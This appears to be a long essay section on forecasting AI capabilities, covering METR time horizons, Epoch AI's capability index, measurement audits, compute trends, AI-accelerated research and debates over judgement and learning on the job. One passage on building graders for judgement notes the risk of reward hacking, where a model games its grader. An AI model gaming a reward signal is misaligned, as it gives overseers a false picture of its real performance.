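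*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the fast pace would be temporary and that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Reinforcement learning had passed that share by October 2026, but METR's November figure showed no slowdown. The prediction also covers 2027, so it could still prove correct.

### Extending the line

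If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its length after t months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d),

where H0 is the present horizon and d is the doubling time. To find when the horizon will reach a given length H, one turns this round: t = d × log2(H / H0). Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year means multiplying by 50, which takes 5.64 doublings.

| From 40 hours to | Doublings | Months at d = 3.6 | Months at d = 7 |
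|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (a working month) | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 5.64 | 20 | 40 |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 8.97 | 32 | 63 |

If the trend is projected from November 2026, AI would be able to complete year-long software tasks with 50% reliability by the summer of 2028 at the faster rate and by early 2030 at the slower one. Reaching 80% reliability would take another 2.3 doublings if the 80% horizon remains one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. That adds 8 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

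These dates assume that d stays the same. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the year-long task would arrive after about 16 months instead of 20. If each took 10% longer, it would arrive after about 26 months. If the doublings kept getting shorter at that rate, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, so the pattern must stop at some point.

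METR chose a constant doubling time because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It did not fit a curve that eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated final level. That level, if there is one, can't be estimated reliably until growth has begun to slow.

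### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers a wider range of tests and does not depend on human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how it works. They fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model had taken every test, but enough had taken several of the same ones to link them all together. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

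score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The software chooses the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

The formula gives an S-curve. As capability rises at a steady rate, the score stays near zero for a long time, climbs quickly through the middle and flattens near 100%. Equal gains in score therefore do not mean equal gains in capability. One can calculate capability from a score s with C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α. Going from 2% to 4%, from 50% to 67% or from 96% to 98% raises capability by about 0.71/α, and going from 10% to 20% raises it by about 0.81/α.

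Projections depend heavily on the curve fitted to the scores. If the best score on a hard benchmark rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a straight line would reach 96% after another 46 years, but an S-curve with capability rising at the same steady rate would get there in about 9. The method's weakness is that low scores are noisy. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% is two more correct answers, which could easily be luck.

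Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability scores had risen by about 0.55 units a year (error range 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scores used no information about task length, but they predicted models' METR time horizons quite well, with an R² of 0.85. The paper's conversion between the two measures implies that a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to time horizons doubling about every four months.

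The index and the time horizon therefore agree on roughly how fast AI was improving, but the index rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. If so, disputes over whether AI is improving "exponentially" are mostly about which scale to use. Even without agreeing on a scale, people can check predictions that AI will do a particular task by a particular date.

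A single number also hides differences between models. On the published version of the index, which uses larger units, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee split the scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Models may also improve at different rates in the two subjects. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, which were mostly about programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, where models have no access to external tools, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

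### How reliable the trend is

Saturation is making every trend harder to follow. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared the usual design for reasoning tests obsolete. That design uses text-only questions with easily graded answers, which experts can solve in a few hours and AI can't. The paper recommended giving up at least one of these features. Tests that involve pictures still work, for example. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part, the best models got about 40% right.

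A trend in test scores is hard to extend over many years because researchers have to keep replacing the tests that AI has mastered, and they look for replacements that it does poorly on. A slower trend on the new tests could mean that progress has slowed, or only that they measure something different.

METR had the same difficulty with its tasks in 2026. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond nearly all the data. The error bars for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than 12 times the lower one, a difference equal to 13 months of progress even at the faster rate. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

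Longer tasks help only if we know how long they take people. In the January collection, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November collection are also estimates. A horizon of a working week therefore means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that METR estimates would take a person a week. Paying experts to spend a week on each of dozens of tasks would be expensive, and some of the experts would fail.

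ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human times could affect METR's estimates. If the times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as one would expect, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

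An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it did. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Other modelling choices seem to matter less. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%, a change much smaller than the error bars for the best models.

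Equal multiples of human time do not add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming equal difficulty, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

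The best models passed through this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so it could account for some, but not all, of the apparent acceleration. On METR's January estimates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, entirely above the easy stretch, though it is based on only two models and the estimate for the second has wide error bars.

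### The audit of August 2026

Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, but concluded that the public data could not support forecasts without strong extra assumptions. The audit covered 62 AI systems and evidence up to 12 August 2026.

Many forecasters would like to predict ability from computing power, but only 7 of the 62 systems in the sample had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026, and none of the 35 models with downloadable weights had a METR horizon. A line through seven points can't show whether computing power, better algorithms or a change in the tests produced the improvement.

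The evidence also comes from few places, with METR's time horizon programme producing 52 (73%) of the audit's 71 quantitative results. METR's results use the same tasks and scoring, so they are not independent confirmations of the trend. Costa does not blame METR and credits its documentation with making the audit possible. The remedy would be for another group to run a similar programme with different tasks.

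Costa also compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new tasks. On average, one doubling on the old tasks corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new ones (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). This would shorten the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to about 137, close to the 131 that METR calculated. The change of tasks therefore accounts for most of the difference between 165 and 131 days.

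Even so, the acceleration also appears in the old tasks, where the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 109 days since 2024. The effect of about 20% from new tasks is too small to explain that change. The trend in AI's performance on METR's kind of task is real, but its rate is uncertain by perhaps a quarter and the present horizon by a factor of two or more.

It is much more doubtful that the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on AI's success at their own employees' tasks. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon at 80% reliability was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment by Naam, and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam also estimated METR-style horizons for the same models from their scores on Epoch AI's index, and these were 33 and 41 times longer.

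Naam's estimates are indirect but plausible. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should have an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, which is 30 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the gap must come from the choice of tasks, since employees may assign vague or impossible ones, while METR removes such tasks from its collection. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolated trend. Four months is a short period, but if the difference persists, the dates in the table above will be far too early for such work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) likewise found that neither of the top two models on Epoch AI's index met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

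### Computing power

A trend in test scores continues only if whatever drives it continues. Computing power is the easiest driver to measure, and its growth has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The number of doublings per year has therefore fallen by about half.

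Growth in METR's horizon did not slow over the same period. Better algorithms, reinforcement learning and a larger share of chips for the leading companies must have made up the difference, and companies can increase the last two only up to a limit. The sales figures also cover all AI chips, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

Money may become a tighter limit than chips. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports that the construction boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. They can borrow for some years, especially if revenue from AI keeps rising. But the shortfall fits Todd's expectation that scaling up would become much harder after about 2028, when the faster trend would reach a working year.

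### AI's contribution to AI research

AI could also speed up the trend by doing more of the research that improves AI. The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal information. METR concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

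Measured on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, progress had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but cited no decisive evidence. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which led them to move their forecasts for automated AI research earlier.

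To double the overall rate of progress, researchers must get much more than twice as much work done. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI improves through both greater computing power and better algorithms, and that AI researchers mainly speed up the improvement in algorithms. On Todd's figures from 2025, computing power grew fourfold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient. Doubling the combined rate through algorithms alone would require them to improve 3.3 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.

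Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so it grows with the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, making research 2 to 3 times as productive takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises the labour multiple to about 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Cotra stresses that her own figure is very uncertain.

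Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes only that if additional labour has already doubled the pace, a shortage of computing power for experiments can't be as strict a limit as some economists had believed. The shortage could still become a strict limit later, when AI supplies far more labour and the number of chips has hardly changed. Some improvements may also appear only in very large models, and researchers can't find those faster without larger training runs.

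METR also ran a small experiment on research speed, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in 8, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups had help from AI, so the total speed-up from AI was probably larger. But the experiment was a pilot with a single task, and a program's running time is very easy to check.

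Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

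The two reports can both be right. Anthropic may have had better models for research, or used them more, and the lower end of METR's range, 1.3, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation on an index. Both accounts are hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative and Google DeepMind assessed itself. Google DeepMind's position was also less settled than its report suggested. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that the company's executive Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

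Public data do not yet show whether Anthropic's progress on the index really doubled. If it did, and the conversion by Ho and colleagues still holds, the time horizon of its best models should now double about every two months. METR's November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no such change. But that estimate covers public models from several companies and averages over a longer period, so it might not reflect a recent speed-up inside one company.

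### Deliberate delays

Companies can also slow the trend deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At the faster doubling time, a horizon six weeks behind schedule is about 23% shorter than it would have been. But Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, so the actual shortfall may be much smaller. The AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues' forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

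Amodei also announced that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This could affect METR's chart more than the training delay does, because the chart shows only public models. If companies keep their best systems private for longer, the published trend will flatten even while those systems keep improving.

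## Judgement, learning on the job and long projects

Almost all the measured trends come from tasks that a program can score, so they would not reveal a barrier in other kinds of task. In 2025 three writers each named an ability that AI systems seemed to lack. Rafael Harth thought the systems were bad at assessing their own thoughts, Dwarkesh Patel thought they could not learn on the job, and Thane Ruthenis thought they mastered separate tasks without mastering whole fields.

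### Generating thoughts and assessing them

Harth argued in early 2025 that intelligence is better understood as two abilities, generating thoughts and telling good ones from bad. He thought language models had gone from below to above human level at generating thoughts within a few years, but were still poor at judging them. Improving only one ability would bring smaller and smaller gains.

Assessment could matter a lot because writing more research proposals helps little if the judge is weak. Suppose a model writes 16 proposals and a judge compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The best proposal has to win four rounds. A judge who guesses will choose it 6% of the time. One who picks the better proposal in 60% of pairs will choose it 13% of the time (0.6^4), and one who does so in 77% of pairs will choose it 35% of the time.

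Harth expected models to improve slowly at long chains of reasoning. He thought they might gain one more reliable step every so many months, rather than regularly doubling the number of steps, and that a naive extrapolation put AGI about 15 years away. He acknowledged a rival view, that sequential reasoning is a single trick and models could soon go from 4 steps to 1,000. He thought two or three years might be enough to decide between them.

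The rival view has done much better on checkable tasks. METR's 50% time horizon rose from about an hour in February 2025 to about a working week in November 2026, more than five doublings in 21 months. Harth had also distinguished long arguments from slowly building concepts on other concepts, as people did in going from addition to multiplication and then to modular arithmetic. He thought building concepts this way might be a harder kind of reasoning. The results of 2026 provide less evidence about it, since they mostly came from applying existing methods.

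The split itself is harder to refute than the forecast, because a defender could say that proof checkers and test suites did the assessing for the models. But a checker judges only the finished proof. While working, a model has to drop bad approaches by itself, and the success of 2026 suggests that training on checkable problems taught models to do this in mathematics. Harth believed that the human brain has specialised machinery for assessing thoughts. His critics replied that the same kind of network could learn both abilities, and that companies would spend heavily on the missing one once they had identified it. The critics seem to have been right about mathematics. Researchers have begun to test whether a model that can assess a proof idea can also assess other kinds of idea.

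### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can recognise a good proposal for AI safety research. Experienced safety researchers compared proposals in pairs, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The team kept only the judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that human researchers would agree with the final labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

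A score of 60% on only 92 pairs, or about 55 correct answers, is barely distinguishable from guessing. Someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right about 4% of the time, and the best of several people tossing coins would do so more often. The gap between 60% and the human figure is much too large to be easily explained by chance.

The labels record what researchers preferred, so a model that disagreed with them could in principle have been right. One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Keeping only the confident judgements probably also made the task easier for people, because it removed the pairs they were unsure about.

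*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some reason to trust the human preferences. It gave six models a snapshot of the scientific literature from 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas, and compared these with what people in those areas published in 2026. Similarity to human work is a doubtful measure of quality because it penalises original ideas, so experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals did worst on expected success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the lowest marks. If the models had been finding good ideas that people had overlooked, those proposals should have scored higher, unless the reviewers shared their field's blind spots.

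The same study fits Harth's division only loosely. The models cited as widely as the human researchers did and took up the same problems and methods, but they seldom arrived at the specific approaches that people later pursued. They may equally have failed to generate the right plan or failed to recognise it.

### METR's judgement tasks of November 2026

The tasks that Kinniment and colleagues published in November included work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models rated arguments less well than people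 did.

Models did improve at evaluation design, however. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is compatible with the first result only if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Even so, a model that produces nearly acceptable designs is much closer to producing useful ones than its predecessors were. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

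The philosophical task was probably based on the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which METR used to test Claude Mythos 5.1 in September (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later (METR, 2026). Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built the dataset, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), for questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method, but on which people can still make progress by arguing. For example, nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is correct, but people can often agree on whether an objection to a specific defence of it succeeds.

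The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short positions. Human raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities, including how central its target is to the position and how successfully it attacks that target, and then gave an overall score. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
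2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So he ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because that premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. A better critique is that the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, is a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave this one between 0.95 and 1.

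Opus 4 had reached its verdict without much reasoning, which Cooper and colleagues call a fairly typical failure. Prompts with worked examples made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

The team also measured how often models ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to the worse errors. Random ratings had a loss of 0.173, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model at the time. So models' judgement of arguments did improve as they became more capable in general.

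Reasoning training seemed to contribute little to this. In ten comparisons of a model with and without written reasoning, the reasoning version did better six times, worse three times and equally well once, and the difference was never more than 0.015. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and that this does not carry over to conceptual questions. If they are right, this supports Harth and Ruthenis. However, the comparisons included no OpenAI models, and the two best scores on the whole list came from GPT-5 and o3-pro, both reasoning models.

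The human standard is also narrow because Emery Cooper alone rated 946 of the 951 critiques. Agreeing with the ratings therefore largely means agreeing with one philosophically trained person, although she revisited her largest disagreements with other raters and with the strongest models. Because AI-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, a model could also score well just by recognising their style.

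### Learning on the job

Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on technology and history, based his argument on more than a hundred hours of trying to make language models useful in producing it. He had them rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help with essays, and rated their work 5 out of 10. He complained that it stayed at 5. A human editor notices small things, thinks about what the audience likes and gets better every month, whereas a model forgets what it learned in a session when the session ends.

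Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and is sent home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play the piece without having practised. However much the teacher improves the notes, no student will learn to play this way. Summaries of earlier sessions have the same weakness, and Patel found that a coding agent would undo a hard-won improvement because the reason for it was missing from the summary.

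In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He also gave even odds that by 2032 it would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he added that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. A product with that label would therefore not contradict his forecasts, and their main dates have yet to arrive.

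Patel also points out that AI companies were paying for thousands of practice environments in which models rehearsed tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that most of this money would be wasted if models were about to learn such things by themselves. One answer is that it is cheaper to teach a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on skills peculiar to one workplace. He describes a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said that one could easily train a model for that. Patel argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a training programme for every such small task.

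Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the difference is one of degree. He argued that people learn at work mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own results less reliably and learn much less from each experience, but they are improving at both. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime and that a coming training run would use 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. By these estimates, models learn much less efficiently than the brain, but a method as efficient as the brain's would already have far more computing power than it needed. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, expected AI to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up the necessary research.

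Patel's objection is weaker against the forecast about hard problems than against forecasts about jobs. An open problem in mathematics comes with a complete statement, so a model can start on it without six months of learning on the job. The objection does apply to problems that take a person months because they must first learn things that nobody has written down, as with Ngo's new laser sensor.

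### Separate tasks or whole fields

Thane Ruthenis took the most pessimistic view of the three in *A Bear Case*, written in early 2025. He argued that language models are very good at some tasks and bad at others, even when the tasks are so similar that any person who could do one could do the other. He thought models were competent only at problems whose solutions were in their training data and at problems very similar to those. In his view, people overestimated how far models could go beyond these because they had a poor idea of what the data contained.

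Several of his predictions were specific enough to check:

| Ruthenis's view in early 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning will probably not lead to AI solving mathematics | Largely wrong |
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Too early: about 40% then, 94% by September 2026 |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
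| Software agents break down once a program becomes complex | Wrong for programs that are easy to check |
| Training will not carry over in any important way to fields without easy checking | Undecided |

The mathematical results are evidence against the picture of isolated points as well as the predictions. A proof that nobody had found cannot have been in the training data. According to Xiaolei Wu's review, OpenAI's October release covered almost all the major open problems in group theory. A defender of the picture could say that each new proof lay close to a known one, but such broad coverage looks much more like command of a field than a few lucky points.

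Ruthenis anticipated this, writing that if AI solved mathematics, he would not know how to estimate the consequences and it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. The model behind the October release fully solved only about 6% of the open problems it attempted, so whether mathematics is solved is disputable, but the model has gone far beyond anything his account led him to expect.

His most important claim, about fields without easy checking, has held up better. He would have predicted both the TASTE results and Redwood Research's finding that good judgement in one field carried over poorly to others. The improvement in evaluation design is evidence against him, unless it came from training on that kind of task.

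### Long projects

Long projects combine all these difficulties, since a worker has to choose goals, learn from early results and notice when a plan has gone wrong. Length alone has been a smaller obstacle than the sceptics thought. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes an Epoch AI report from April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a task Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks. But the model had an existing program to copy, so somebody else had already decided what the software should do.

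Models do less well when they have to make that decision. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had completed before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In the autumn, METR (2026) judged its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step forward on tasks that can be checked, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of this second assessment before METR approved it.

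Ordinary office work also looks harder for AI than the benchmarks. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and has no automatic score. In its follow-up study, agents' results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Naam found that the *AI 2027* scenario overestimated horizons on employees' own tasks even more than the benchmarks did, by a factor of 111 at OpenAI and 114 at Google. The milestones on Cotra's list that AI has not yet reached, such as planning a wedding, are similarly messy projects.

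### Three replies

Optimists can argue that AI models are developing judgement, but later than other skills. The evidence from evaluation design and from ratings of philosophical arguments supports this view, and Greenblatt makes the same kind of argument in reply to Patel. There is also good reason to expect a delay, because developers make the fastest progress on what they can measure quickly. But a delay should eventually end, and in METR's November 2026 results models still rated arguments less well than people did.

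A second reply is that developers can build graders for judgement. People can supply ratings on a modest scale. At 5 to 15 minutes for a short critique, the 1,458 ratings that Cooper and colleagues collected would take roughly 120 to 360 hours, and somewhat more with the longer texts. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero received about 5.3 million verdicts during its training, more than any group of experts could supply. A trained grader would have to replace the experts, which brings back the risk of reward hacking. In research, the grader would also reproduce the experts' disagreements. If good researchers match the agreed labels only 77% of the time, a grader that imitates them perfectly will still give unreliable feedback.

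The remaining reply is that AI may not need judgement to speed up progress. It could do the checkable part of AI research so fast that people, supplying the judgement, would soon develop systems that have it. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. People can also make up for weak judgement by having agents try many more ideas than a human team could. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that without a reliable filter, this may only produce more flawed experiments.

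The work left for people limits the speed-up. If judgement takes up a fifth of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research becomes at most five times faster. Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to create that ability. His objection is strongest against full automation, because a team of people and AI systems still has the people's ability to learn. This reply works if such a team speeds up research.

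### Whether the forecast is true by definition

A critic could suspect that the forecast holds only because its defenders call a task "procedural" once AI can do it. They would count theorem-proving as procedural if AI proved a theorem, but exclude picking good research proposals as judgement if AI failed at it. A forecast defended in this way can never fail. It would have been just as true in 1997, when chess might have been the only hard task in the procedural group.

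The charge is fair against anyone who sorts the tasks after seeing the results, but not against someone who fixes the definition beforehand and applies it without regard to what AI can do. Barnett's version meets this standard because he named the task, the time limit and the human opponents in February 2025. The general definition, a sequence of steps that someone could state and check, also covers some tasks that AI does badly. Assigning diagnosis codes from a manual is largely procedural, yet GPT-5 did it badly. The FrontierMath problems that the best system still fails are procedural too. These failures count against the claim that AI can solve any procedural problem, so the claim is not empty.

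The definition can also exclude successes that would otherwise support the forecast. An expert who recognises a macrophage usually can't list the steps, although a laboratory can check the answer. A model that learned to recognise macrophages would have solved a checkable problem, but that wouldn't count as procedural reasoning.

Some judgement tasks will become checkable. For example, if METR found a quick and reliable way next year to score evaluation designs, models might soon become very good at designing evaluations. Forecasters should then count this as a judgement task that AI had learned, because it was one when they made the forecast.

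The same objection applies to Ruthenis's theory. If we assume that the solution to every problem an AI solves was somewhere in its training data, and nobody can inspect the data, then no success can refute the theory. Proofs of previously unproved theorems are valuable evidence partly because they could not have been in the training data.

A fixed definition keeps the forecast from being reinterpreted later, but it also makes the forecast narrower than the phrase "any problem that top humans can solve" suggests. Patel observes that a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work comes from the top percentile of people. If those people stand out mainly for their choice of problems, the forecast leaves out much of what makes them exceptional. Even in mathematics, where a finished proof can be checked, choosing the approach takes judgement, and a human mathematician made that choice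 for the Riemann hypothesis.

### A lasting gap or a delay

The most useful evidence would be the scores of successive models on a judgement test that nobody has trained them for. If judgement is only delayed, these scores should rise towards those of experts, some way behind the scores on checkable tasks. They should stay flat if the gap is lasting, even as mathematics and programming continue to improve. A jump on TASTE after a company had trained a model on thousands of rated safety proposals would not be enough to show that the gap is only a delay. The model would also have to get better at choosing between proposals in other fields, such as biology.

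Existing tests are too small to show this clearly. With 92 pairs, two models can differ by ten percentage points by chance. Detecting a five-point improvement would take roughly 700 pairs, or somewhat fewer if both models judged the same pairs. Scoring choices by their results instead of by expert opinion would also help. *TasteVal* (2026) comes closer to this. Its 24 human experts plan experiments with the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems. The same AI model writes the code for both, so differences in programming skill should not affect the outcome. At least two experts attempt each task, and their best attempt is the standard for comparison.

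Learning on the job needs a different measurement, because one score can't show whether a worker is improving. An employer could give an AI system and a newly hired person the same job and the same feedback, and compare their work in the first week and again after six months. If Patel is right, the person will have improved much more, even if the AI started well ahead.

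## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to the expert surveys

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, assumed that success on formal problems would carry over to judgement, and most of the dates they predicted were decades too early. Researchers surveyed between 2016 and 2024 expected AI to reach research level in mathematics decades later than it did.

### Early predictions

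In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives his estimate as a 30% pass rate by 2000.

Simon and Newell (1958) were more specific. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, which Simon had delivered as a speech in November 1957, they made four predictions for the next ten years. The two easiest to score concerned chess and mathematics. The other two were that critics would find considerable aesthetic value in music written by computers, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The psychology prediction failed. The music prediction is hard to score because they didn't say which critics would have to agree.

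Simon went further in a 1965 book, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation.

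| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest, more clearly 2026 |
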